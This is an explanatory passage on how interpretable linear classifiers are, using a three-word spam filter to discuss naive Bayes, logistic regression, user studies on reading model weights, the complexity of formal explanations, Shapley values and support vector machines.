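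Prototype theories in psychology hold that people categorise things in a similar way, by comparing them with a summary of the category's typical features. Exemplar theories hold that people compare new things with individual examples they remember. ALCOVE, an exemplar model, has inputs that respond to features such as size and brightness, a middle layer of nodes that each respond to one particular object, and outputs that stand for categories. Shea notes that the middle nodes correlate with the object's category as well as with the object. He concludes that they represent objects, because the network's success is easier to explain if it first recognises the object and then looks up its category.

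Naive Bayes is closer to a prototype model, since it stores totals rather than individual messages, whereas a support vector machine keeps some of its training examples. The totals can be misleading if a category contains distinct groups. In the earlier example of an advertising campaign, the stored figure of 60% for each word is accurate for spam as a whole but describes neither the campaign's messages (90%) nor the other spam (10%).

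F. Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese showed in 1995 that prototype and exemplar models can both be understood as estimating how common each combination of features is within a category. Prototype models assume that the distribution has a simple shape around a centre, while exemplar models build it up from remembered items. John Anderson's 1991 model of categorisation falls between the two. It groups similar items into clusters and treats features as independent within each cluster, so it works like naive Bayes, except that the number of groups depends on the data. Anderson's model could learn separate descriptions of the campaign and the other spam.

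Standard prototype models add up evidence from separate features, so they predict that people will more easily learn categories that a linear classifier can separate. Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981 by teaching people small artificial categories, some linearly separable and some not. They found no sign that the separable ones were easier to learn. In 2001, Mark Blair and Donald Homa found an advantage when people had to learn four categories instead of two, so the question isn't settled. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a list of weights resembles a person's concept of spam just because both pick out much the same messages.

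The most modest view is that the parameters only define a boundary. The decisions of any linear classifier with a fixed cut-off depend only on this boundary, so multiplying the constant and all the weights by ten would leave every decision the same. But a boundary doesn't show how far the category extends beyond it. In the earlier example with bell curves, a message written entirely in capitals has log odds of 0.1 × (100 − 15) = 8.5, or a probability of 0.9998, of being spam. Yet it is eight standard deviations from the average spam message and probably unlike anything in the training mail.

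Someone could use the stored averages and standard deviations to notice this and distrust the result, but the weight and the constant alone would not be enough. So the boundary view is right about a weighted sum on its own, but it leaves out part of what naive Bayes stores.

### Single numbers and whole models

Most of the answers so far assume that each parameter represents something by itself. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the phenomenon. Their example uses school grades in Portugal, which run from 0 to 20:

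predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The predicted maths grade of a student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, is 10.46. The 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two subjects, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91.

They then describe a neural network that predicts maths grades from all the available information about each student. Its mean squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, although the extra information may explain some of the improvement. None of the network's weights has a meaning like that of 0.77, because the effect of each depends on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues say that such a model represents only as a whole, which they call "holistic representationality". If it predicts well, its outputs approximate how grades depend on the inputs, and researchers can study that relationship by analysing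 the whole model.

Both classifiers in this report fall somewhere on a continuum between the two kinds of model. The stored probabilities of naive Bayes are about as elementwise as parameters can be, since each is a proportion that anyone can work out by counting. But the definition also covers relations. Naive Bayes multiplies its likelihood ratios, which represents words as independent when they rarely are.

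Jointly fitted weights are further from an elementwise representation, in which each parameter stands for something on its own. The −1.39 for "delivery" has meaning only relative to the other words in the model. When "free" and "offer" always occur together, their individual weights lack even this relative meaning, and only the sum of the two represents anything about the mail.

When a word is duplicated, naive Bayes therefore stores correct proportions but gives a wrong probability, whereas logistic regression can give the right probability even though its individual weights are arbitrary.

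One can also recover simple facts from a model as a whole. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend averaging its predictions over real items that share a value of some feature. In the "delivery" example, the predicted probability of spam averages 79% for messages that contain the word and 43% for those that don't. The difference correctly shows a positive association between the word and spam, even though the word's weight is negative. Like converting filters into patterns, this method requires a sample of mail as well as the parameters.

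*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that the loss of elementwise meaning need not be the serious defect some people consider it, because scientists can learn from approximate descriptions of a whole model if they test them against evidence. For a linear classifier, though, the data needed for such a description may be enough to answer the question directly. For example, anyone with the labelled training mail could get the 79% and 43% by counting.

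### Bleggs and rubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Neural Categories*, on the website Read the Sequences, compares two ways of storing a category. He imagines a factory that sorts objects called bleggs and rubes. A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furry, glows in the dark, and contains vanadium. A typical rube is a smooth red cube that doesn't glow and contains palladium. The task is to predict an object's unseen features from those a worker has already observed.

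One network has a node for each of the five features and a connection between every pair. Training strengthens a connection when its two features often occur together. If a worker sees that an object is furry and egg-shaped, activity spreads through the connections until the network settles, usually with the nodes for glowing and vanadium active. The network has no node for "blegg", so only the network as a whole represents the category.

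The other network has a sixth node for the category, which is connected to each of the five features, and the features are not connected to each other. The observed features activate the category node, which then activates the unobserved features. This takes a single step, while the first network may take a long time to settle and can count evidence twice as activity passes back and forth. With 500 features, the network with a category node needs only 500 connections, while the first network needs 124,750.

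Connections between features can store some patterns that a category node can't. Suppose red objects never glow, but furry red objects are otherwise like bleggs. The fully connected network can store this with a strong negative connection between red and glowing, but the network with a category node has no direct connection between the two. Yudkowsky adds that neither network can easily store a rule like exclusive-or, in which two features each suggest vanadium but together always mean palladium.

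*Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, on Read the Sequences, points out that the network with a category node can be exactly equivalent to naive Bayes. For this, the central node must have an S-shaped response, which turns log odds into a probability, and the weights must match the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. People who understand this equivalence can attach "understandable meanings to the learned network weights".

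The spam filter can make the same kind of two-step prediction. Suppose we have read only the first half of a message, found the word "free", and want to know whether "meeting" occurs in the rest. The message is spam with a probability of 6/7, and "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail:

(6/7) × 5% + (1/7) × 40% = 10%

Before we read anything, the probability was 22.5%. Naive Bayes can make this prediction because it stores a description of each category, whereas the weights of a logistic regression can only be used to predict a category from words.

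However, what the weights mean depends on how the network got them, not on its shape. If the same central node learned by repeated correction, and the features depended on one another, its weights would be fitted jointly, like the −1.39 for "delivery".

Naive Bayes requires only that the features be independent once the category is known, so the central node need not stand for a hidden cause that gives bleggs their features. There may be nothing in the world that corresponds to "bleggness", and the method can divide things into useful groups even if their features have quite different causes. Yudkowsky thinks, however, that hidden causes help explain why naive Bayes often works. Cat DNA, for example, is behind most of the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

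The category "spam" could consist of messages written by a single criminal gang, or of a mixture of adverts, frauds and chain letters that people happen to call by one name. Both could produce the same proportions for the filter's three words, so the parameters wouldn't show which was true.

### What the numbers leave out

The filter stores nothing about how words relate to each other in a message. "Free" counts the same in "Are you free for lunch?" and "Claim your free prize". The filter can use the phrase "free prize" as a feature only if a person thinks to add it or a program finds it by searching.

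Freiesleben and colleagues point out that models trained to predict labels generally represent only associations, not causes. The slope of 0.77 doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would improve a student's maths. If a fraudster deletes "free" from a message that doesn't contain "meeting", the model's odds of spam fall from 9.5 to about 0.7, but the message is still a fraud.

A person who knows why spammers write "free" can guess that "bonus" or "no cost" would serve the same purpose. The filter stores only the association between "free" and spam, not the reason for it, so it can't extend what it has learned to a word it doesn't check.

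Finally, the name "spam" has no effect on the parameters. Training uses labels of 1 and 0, and the parameters would be the same if people had called the two classes "bleggs" and "rubes". The parameters are connected to spam because someone who understood the word chose the labels. Part of what that person understood may not be in the messages. Suppose a shop sends the same advert to a customer who asked for it and to a stranger who didn't. Only the stranger's copy is spam, but the filter gives both copies the same score because they contain the same words.

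## Can people predict and check a classifier from its parameters?

A patient reader can work out by hand how the three-word filter will classify any message, but people may not do this in practice. Someone who correctly predicts a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong. Several research groups have tested these abilities by showing people a model's weights and giving them tasks.

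### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which adds up weighted features as a linear classifier does, but outputs the total, here a price in dollars, instead of using it to choose a category.

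The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used these two and six more. Four groups each saw one of the two versions, either with its weights or with only its predictions, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. The two versions predicted the same rounded price for all but one apartment, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

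People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw eight did worse than every other group, including people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned to compare eight weights with none, but they found the same pattern in the second experiment, in which they divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. So showing the weights can make a model easier to predict when there are few of them, but showing a longer list can make it harder.

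The number of weights may not be the only reason. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms because bedrooms and bathrooms were already separate features. Like the −1.39 for "delivery", the weight makes sense given the other features, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who reads it as "more rooms make an apartment cheaper".

Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to make better use of it. On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. But those who saw two weights departed from the model's predictions about as much as those who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. In the third experiment, the researchers measured how far each person moved an initial estimate towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference between these groups.

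### Catching mistakes

The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model priced them far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't. Their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were also less accurate, and people with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

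In the third experiment this difference disappeared. Participants had priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, so they may already have noticed the odd layouts. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself, and they tested this in the fourth experiment with 800 people and the two-feature model. Half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who saw the weights once again corrected the model less. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and whether they also saw the weights made no significant difference.

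This result is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it. People might instead have trusted the price more because they could see a calculation behind it, and the warning might have given them a reason to doubt that calculation. Either way, seeing the weights did not by itself help people catch mistakes, but a short warning did.

The weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, though. They were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, and they chose apartments with extra bathrooms because they could see from the $350,000 weight that the model would overprice them. The participants, in contrast, were judging one apartment at a time. Someone checking the spam filter could also use its weights to look for failures. The largest positive weight is on "free", so it would be sensible to test legitimate messages that contain the word, such as "Are you free for lunch?"

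These participants were laypeople working on a single task, and experts might do better. Classifiers also raise a difficulty that this linear regression doesn't.

### From log odds to probabilities

In a linear model of apartment prices with a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, an extra bathroom adds that amount to the predicted price of any apartment. In a logistic regression, a one-unit increase in a feature adds a fixed amount to the log odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability.

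Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks of some bad outcome are 0.10 and 0.25. A feature with a weight of 1.61 then rises by one unit for both of them. This multiplies their odds by e^1.61, which is about 5:

Alice: odds 0.10/0.90 = 0.111, times 5 is 0.556, so the new risk is 0.556/1.556 = 0.357

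Bob: odds 0.25/0.75 = 0.333, times 5 is 1.667, so the new risk is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625

The same weight adds 0.257 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 0.5, only Bob crosses it. For someone who started at a risk of 0.90, the increase would be only 0.078.

### A straight line instead of a curve

Dervovic and colleagues suggest replacing the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into probabilities with a straight line:

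probability = 0.5 + score/5.2

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. This approximation has the smallest squared error of any made of three straight pieces (5.2 is rounded). It can be applied to an already trained model, and the result is called a linearised additive model. Dividing a weight by 5.2 gives the change in probability, so a weight of 1.61 becomes a change of 0.31 for everyone. Risks of 0.10 and 0.25 in the linearised model would rise to 0.41 and 0.56, and again only Bob, at 0.56, would cross the cut-off.

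In the spam filter, the starting probability becomes 0.43, "free" adds 0.50 and "meeting" subtracts 0.49.

| Message contains | Original probability of spam | Linearised probability |
|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 0.905 | 0.933 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 0.429 | 0.445 |
| neither | 0.413 | 0.432 |
| "meeting" only | 0.053 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the line and the curve always give the same decisions, because both pass through 0.5 when the score is 0. But the line turns every probability below about 7% into 0 and every one above about 93% into 1. Sahami and colleagues' filter acted only when the probability was above 99.9%, so this approximation would be no use for it.

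Dervovic and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 24 credit and bankruptcy data sets. One measure was how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case from the category than to one from outside it. For two fairly elaborate additive models, this fell by about 0.3 percentage points. For a simple logistic regression the typical loss was zero, but on about half of the data sets this model was little or no better than guessing, so there was little performance to lose. On the Australian and Japanese credit data, where it did well, it also lost about 0.3 points.

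Calibration worsened somewhat more. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies grew by around 0.005, and the largest gap by around 0.03. On data from the lender Lending Club, over 80% of the elaborate models' linearised predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so the curve is the better choice for a user who needs to tell a 95% risk from a 99.9% risk.

### Testing the two versions on experts

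The same team then tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, where the team also worked. Participants saw the weights of a logistic model with two features and the weights of its linearised version. In each of six scenarios, they saw an input and both models' outputs, and then a change to one feature. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "I don't know".

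In two of the scenarios, for example, a feature with a logistic weight of 0.301 rose by 3.455. The logistic output went up by 0.126 when it started at 0.088, and by 0.175 when it started at 0.686. The linearised output went up by 0.20 both times.

Participants did better with the linearised models on both the direction and the size of the change. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for size. The gap for direction was small because the sign of a weight gives the direction in either model. For size, most answers were correct with the linearised models, while "I don't know" was the most common answer with the logistic ones. Most participants still said that neither kind of model was easier to reason about. Of the rest, 13 preferred the linearised version and one preferred the logistic one.

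The study's design made the logistic models look harder to predict than they are. The researchers didn't tell participants the model type, so people had to infer its behaviour from a few worked examples. They allowed calculators but encouraged participants to use intuition. In the two scenarios above, the linearised answer exactly matched one of the options, while the logistic answers fell between them. The study supports the conclusion that even skilled people can't read changes in probability off logistic weights at a glance, though someone who knew the formula and had a calculator could work them out exactly.

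### Are log odds the wrong unit?

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic about log odds. They cite psychological research in which people's stated confidence was proportional to log odds, and their answers were less biased in log odds than on a linear scale. The two views are compatible, because people may find it natural to add up evidence in log odds and still be bad at converting the total into a probability. A nomogram does this conversion with a printed scale, without losing accuracy at the extremes.

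In their own study, people also had trouble with other parts of the calculation. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners, who first took a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then used weights of evidence to explain how a model sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle. Seven struggled with base rates, and on average participants spent a third of the tutorial on them. Most ended up ignoring the base rates or using them incorrectly. Some also confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

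Seven of the ten participants could nevertheless use the explanations, which ruled out groups of categories in stages, to say correctly why the model had rejected particular categories. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers. But the study had no comparison group, so we don't know how participants would have done with a different kind of explanation. The model was also a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the weights of evidence came from a second model fitted to its predictions, not from its own parameters.

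### What people do with a list of weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using up to six measurements of each. Some participants learned the weights of a logistic regression that imitated the network, some a decision tree, and some both. In some trials they could see the weights or the tree on screen, and in others they had to rely on memory. Another 300 people had failed a simple comprehension test, so the results describe only about half of those who tried.

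The weights agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so anyone who followed them exactly would have scored 90%. People scored only 65.6% on mushrooms when they could see the weights, where guessing would give 50%. They did not do significantly better seeing the weights than remembering them. They did do significantly better when they could see the decision tree, scoring 78.7% on mushrooms with the tree visible and 63.9% without it.

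Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to memorise than rules, but people may have made little use of the exact numbers even when they could see them. Participants also learned the network's answer after each trial, so they could have picked up some of its behaviour without the weights. Listing three weights or six made no significant difference, so the harm that eight weights did in the apartment experiments may not begin at any particular number of weights.

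Interviews with 24 students show the shortcuts people use instead of doing the full calculation. Some did the arithmetic roughly, skipping the small terms, and got stuck when the total was close to zero. Others remembered little more than the sign of each weight and judged by eye whether each measurement was high or low. Someone who used only the signs in the spam filter couldn't classify a message with both "free" and "meeting", because one word counts for spam and the other against it.

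People found it harder still to change a decision by altering one measurement so that the network gave the opposite answer. With a linear classifier, the required change is the score divided by the weight. If a spam filter gives a message a score of 1, and capitals have a weight of 0.1 per percentage point, the sender must cut the share of capitals by just over 10 points. On wines, people who had learned the weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned the decision tree. Some attempts failed even when people used the weights correctly, because the weights only approximated the network.

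### Predicting a model without its parameters

People can sometimes predict a model very well without seeing its parameters. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no information about how the algorithm worked, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

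People predicted most accurately when the algorithm followed a single, familiar concept and applied it much as a person would. If any of these conditions failed, they did little better than guessing. Some algorithms that used large language models were easy to predict, while some that only counted terms were not. A short list of parameters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict a model's output.

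By the same reasoning, people could usually predict an accurate spam filter's output by judging whether a message is spam. But this method fails on the messages the filter gets wrong. People would expect the filter to let "Are you free for lunch?" through, and would have to look at the weights or try the message to find out that the filter blocks it.

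## What can an algorithm work out from the parameters alone?

People often mispredict a classifier because they skip the arithmetic. An algorithm does the arithmetic, but it can't try every input. A filter that checks for 500 words has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, a 151-digit number. Answering a question about all of them requires a shortcut, which linear classifiers allow for some questions but probably not for others.

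### Facts that settle a decision

Someone whose message was blocked might ask which of its features were enough to get it blocked. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. "Smallest" can mean that no other such set has fewer features, or only that removing any feature would break the guarantee.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, show how to find an explanation with the fewest possible features:

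1. Calculate the item's score and its distance from the cut-off.
2. For each feature, work out how far a different value could move the score towards the opposite decision.
3. Sort the features by this amount and drop them, starting with the smallest, for as long as the dropped features together couldn't reach the cut-off.

The features that remain are the explanation. No smaller set would work, because these features could move the score furthest if they were free to change. Sorting is the slowest step and takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n features, which is a few thousand steps for 500 words.

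The message with "free" but not "meeting" scores 2.25. Removing "free" would lower the score by 2.60, adding "meeting" would lower it by 2.54, and "attached" has no effect. The algorithm therefore drops "attached" and keeps the presence of "free" and the absence of "meeting", since changing either one would take the score below zero.

A message with "meeting" but not "free" scores −2.89, so the filter lets it through. Adding "free" would raise the score by 2.60 and removing "meeting" would raise it by 2.54, but neither change alone would bring it to zero. The presence of "meeting" or the absence of "free" is therefore enough on its own to guarantee that the message gets through, so the decision has two equally short explanations.

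Larger classifiers can have far more explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes on 37 data sets and listed up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 items. The average was about 29,000 per item, and some items reached the limit. The algorithm never took more than 12 seconds to list the explanations, but a person would have to choose which to read.

The guarantee also covers combinations of features that never occur. Suppose the filter also checks for "offer", the exact copy of "free" from the earlier example. For a message with both words and no "meeting", any two of these three facts are sufficient, but no single fact is. In real mail "free" alone would be enough, because "offer" would come with it and the two together outweigh "meeting". The algorithm adds a second fact to rule out messages with "free" and "meeting" but no "offer", which never occur.

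### From parameters to a decision diagram

An algorithm can also describe a classifier's decisions without weights. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm turns naive Bayes into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one feature at a time and ends in a decision. For the three-word filter, the diagram needs only two tests. It first checks for "free" and lets the message through if the word is absent. If "free" is present, it checks for "meeting" and flags the message only if that word is absent.

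The algorithm updates the odds after each answer, leaving a smaller naive Bayes classifier with new starting odds and fewer words to check. Often two different sets of answers lead to starting odds so close that all later decisions are the same. The diagram then needs only one branch for both, which keeps it small.

The algorithm calculates how far the starting odds can move without changing any decision. For the spam filter, the share of spam can be anything from 9.5% to just under 57.1%. Changing this share can produce only five decision rules. As the share rises, the filter goes from flagging nothing to flagging messages with "free" but not "meeting", then also messages with both words, then also messages with neither, and finally everything.

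Chan and Darwiche built diagrams for randomly generated classifiers with 30 yes-or-no features, which have about a billion possible inputs. With a good ordering of the features, the diagrams had about 50,000 nodes on average. The diagram for a mushroom classifier with 10¹⁴ possible inputs had 43,638 nodes. But in the worst case, the size doubles with every two features added. Chan and Darwiche expected the method to be practical up to about 50 features. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested a later program that builds a similar kind of diagram. It ran out of memory or took longer than two hours on 28 of their 37 classifiers.

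When a diagram is small enough to build, it can show whether two classifiers agree on every input, or how many inputs they disagree on. Someone could use it to check whether rounding the parameters changes any decision, or whether a new medical test could ever change a diagnosis.

Such comparisons show that the parameters contain more than the decision rule needs. For example, the formula

score = −0.5 + free − meeting

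makes exactly the same decisions as the spam filter. Someone who saw only the decisions couldn't tell which formula produced them, or learn that "free" occurs in 60% of spam. Conversely, someone who compared only the weights might think that the two filters behaved differently.

### Which questions have shortcuts?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. It covers linear classifiers, decision trees and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no features. In this table, "easy" means some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

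| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this item that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these feature values fix the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that fixes it? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a positive decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

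The results partly support linear classifiers' reputation for being interpretable, since in three of the four rows the question is easier to answer for linear classifiers than for networks. They don't show whether linear classifiers or trees are more interpretable, because one question is easier to answer for linear classifiers and another is easier for trees.

An algorithm can find the smallest change that reverses a decision by altering the features in order of how far each moves the score towards the opposite decision. People found a similar task hard even after learning the weights. For the flagged message, removing "free" or adding "meeting" is enough. The message with "meeting" but not "free" needs both words changed before the filter will flag it.

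The last row is the exception. If we know only that a message contains "free", then "meeting" and "attached" can each be present or absent, and the filter flags two of the four combinations. In a tree, an algorithm can count the flagged combinations branch by branch. In a linear classifier, it has to count how many combinations of weights add up to more than a given total, and no known method does this both quickly and exactly for every set of weights.

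This difficulty depends on how precise the weights are. Suppose a filter has 500 words, with each weight between −3 and 3 and rounded to two decimal places. The weights can then add up to at most about 150,000 different totals. An algorithm can go through the words one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total, which takes at most about 75 million updates, instead of checking all 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Barceló and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for any linear classifier but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

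Their results concern the worst case, and they don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A model may still be hard for a person to understand even if an algorithm can answer questions about it quickly.

### One message or every message

The easy questions for linear classifiers are about a single item. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask similar questions about all items at once, such as which features one needs to know to predict the decision for any message. For the spam filter, these are "free" and "meeting". They prove that there is always exactly one smallest such set, whereas a single decision can have a huge number of explanations.

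Finding this set is easy for decision trees but hard for linear classifiers. The problem is in the same complexity class for linear classifiers as for multilayer networks, so linear classifiers lose their advantage over those networks here.

A feature can have a nonzero weight and still never affect a decision. The filter's possible scores are 2.25, −0.29, −0.35 and −2.89. If a fourth word were added with a linear weight of 0.20 and the other numbers stayed the same, it could raise −0.29 only to −0.09, so it would never change a decision. With a weight of 0.30 it would, because a message with "free", "meeting" and the new word would score just above zero. Whether a small weight ever matters therefore depends on how close the other features can bring the score to the cut-off. With hundreds of words, finding this out means searching through an enormous number of sums.

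Continuous features remove this problem. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature, such as linear models. If every feature is continuous and its function is smooth, a feature is irrelevant to all decisions only if its contribution is always zero. For a linear classifier, an algorithm can check this by testing whether the feature's weight is zero.

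### Explanations that are almost certain

An explanation can be very long if it must guarantee the classifier's output whatever the values of the features it leaves out. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the classifier outputs "yes" if the weights of the features present total at least 1,250. If all the features are present, such an explanation must include the first feature and 250 others.

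Yet the first feature is almost enough by itself. If each of the others is present or absent at random, with equal probability, about 500 of them will be present, twice as many as needed. The decision is then "yes" with a probability above 99.9999%. So if we accept a risk of less than one in a million that the decision will be different, the explanation needs only one feature instead of 251.

Calculating such probabilities exactly is hard for the same reason that counting is, but estimating them is much easier. Filling in the unknown features at random about 18,400 times is enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Subercaseaux and colleagues combine this sampling with the sorting method. For linear classifiers, their algorithm efficiently finds a shortest explanation for a probability very close to the one the user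 asked for. They report that linear classifiers are the first class of models with such a result, and that the same task is hard for decision trees.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), one of several recent papers on this approach, describes a wider move to probabilistic explanations but notes that many kinds of explanation with guarantees are still hard to compute, especially for complex models.

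The probabilities also depend on what we assume about the unknown features. If "meeting" is equally likely to be present or absent, "free" alone leads to a flag only half the time. But in the filter's table, only 10% of messages with "free" also contain "meeting", so in mail like the training set, "free" alone leads to a flag 90% of the time. The proof that the sorting method works assumes all the unknown features are equally likely to be present, which isn't true of words in real mail.

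### When dividing up a prediction is hard

Some explanations give every feature a share of the prediction instead of picking out a few. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide the difference between the classifier's output for one item and its average output. A feature's share is the change in expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the item's features could be revealed one at a time.

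Suppose "free" occurs in 35% of all mail and "meeting" in 22.5%, as in the training set, and treat the words as independent. The filter's average probability of spam is then 0.495. For the message with "free" but not "meeting", revealing "free" first raises the expected probability to 0.798, and revealing that "meeting" is absent raises it to 0.905. In the other order, it rises to 0.585 and then to 0.905. Averaging the two orders gives "free" a share of 0.31 and the absence of "meeting" a share of 0.10.

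The calculation is much simpler for log odds. Each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average:

"free": 2.60 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.69

"meeting": −2.54 × (0 − 0.225) = 0.57

This takes one multiplication per feature, even with 500 words. No such formula exists for probabilities, because the S-shaped curve makes each word's effect depend on the other words.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that if features are independent, a model's Shapley values can be calculated quickly if and only if its exact average output can. They also prove that both calculations are computationally hard for logistic regression and naive Bayes with probabilities as outputs, even when the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

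The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a logistic regression can have one feature for each number, indicating whether that number is selected. Its weights can be set so that the output is almost 1 if the selected numbers add up to more than 3, half the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible selections add up to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8.

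Each selection can be paired with the numbers it leaves out. If the two sums differ, exactly one of them is above half the total. If every pair were like this, the average would be 4/8. The actual average is 1/8 lower because one pair, 3 against 1 and 2, has equal sums, so neither is above half. Anyone who could calculate the average exactly could therefore also count the equal splits, and no fast method is known for doing that with long lists of large numbers.

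This result concerns exact answers for the most difficult sets of weights, so it is less worrying for a spam filter than it sounds. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz find a similar contrast for Shapley values, which are hard to compute exactly in general when the output is a yes-or-no decision, but easy when the output is the score before the cut-off. The three also show that less precise weights can make the calculation feasible for decisions, because an algorithm can again keep a tally of totals.

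Dependence between features is a more serious problem, because it can make exact Shapley values hard to calculate even for a model that just outputs the value of one feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this both for features that follow a naive Bayes model and for calculations that use the feature combinations found in an actual data set. Software often avoids the difficulty by treating features as independent. For a filter whose training messages contain "free" and "offer" only together, this means averaging over messages that contain one word without the other.

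## How does a support vector machine compare?

A linear support vector machine has one weight per feature, so the shortcuts for linear classifiers also work on it. It can also be written as a list of training examples with a number attached to each, and for some support vector machines that list is the only finite description.

### Two descriptions of one boundary

Suppose there are two training points, (1, 1) in the category and (−1, −1) outside it. Many lines separate them, such as the vertical line through the origin, which is at a distance of 1 from each point. A support vector machine picks the separating line with the largest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest training point. Here that line is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41.

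Training finds the line by looking for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example in the category a score of at least 1 and every other example a score of at most −1. A point's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the square root of that sum, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. The result is

score = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, call such weights "direct" parameters. They also describe the rule with "dual" parameters, which are multipliers on the training examples. Adding up the examples in the category and subtracting the others, each times its multiplier, gives the weights. In this case both multipliers are 0.25:

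0.25 × (1, 1) − 0.25 × (−1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5)

To score a new point from the dual description, we take its dot product with each stored example, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the point (2, 0), the dot products are 2 and −2, so the score is 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × (−2) = 1, the same as the score computed from the weights.

Another training example in the category, at (3, 2), would score 2.5, well outside the margin. Its multiplier would be zero, so deleting it would not change the classifier. The examples with non-zero multipliers are the support vectors.

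### The spam filter with a margin

Spam and legitimate mail overlap, so no boundary based on three words can separate them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by letting examples fall short of the margin at a price. In the usual version, training minimises

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (total shortfall)

A spam message's shortfall is how far its score is below 1, and a legitimate message's is how far its score is above −1. The user chooses C.

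We can try this on the filter's 200 training messages with C = 1, leaving out "attached" and assuming that "free" and "meeting" are independent within each category. The result is

score = −1 + 2 × free + 0 × meeting

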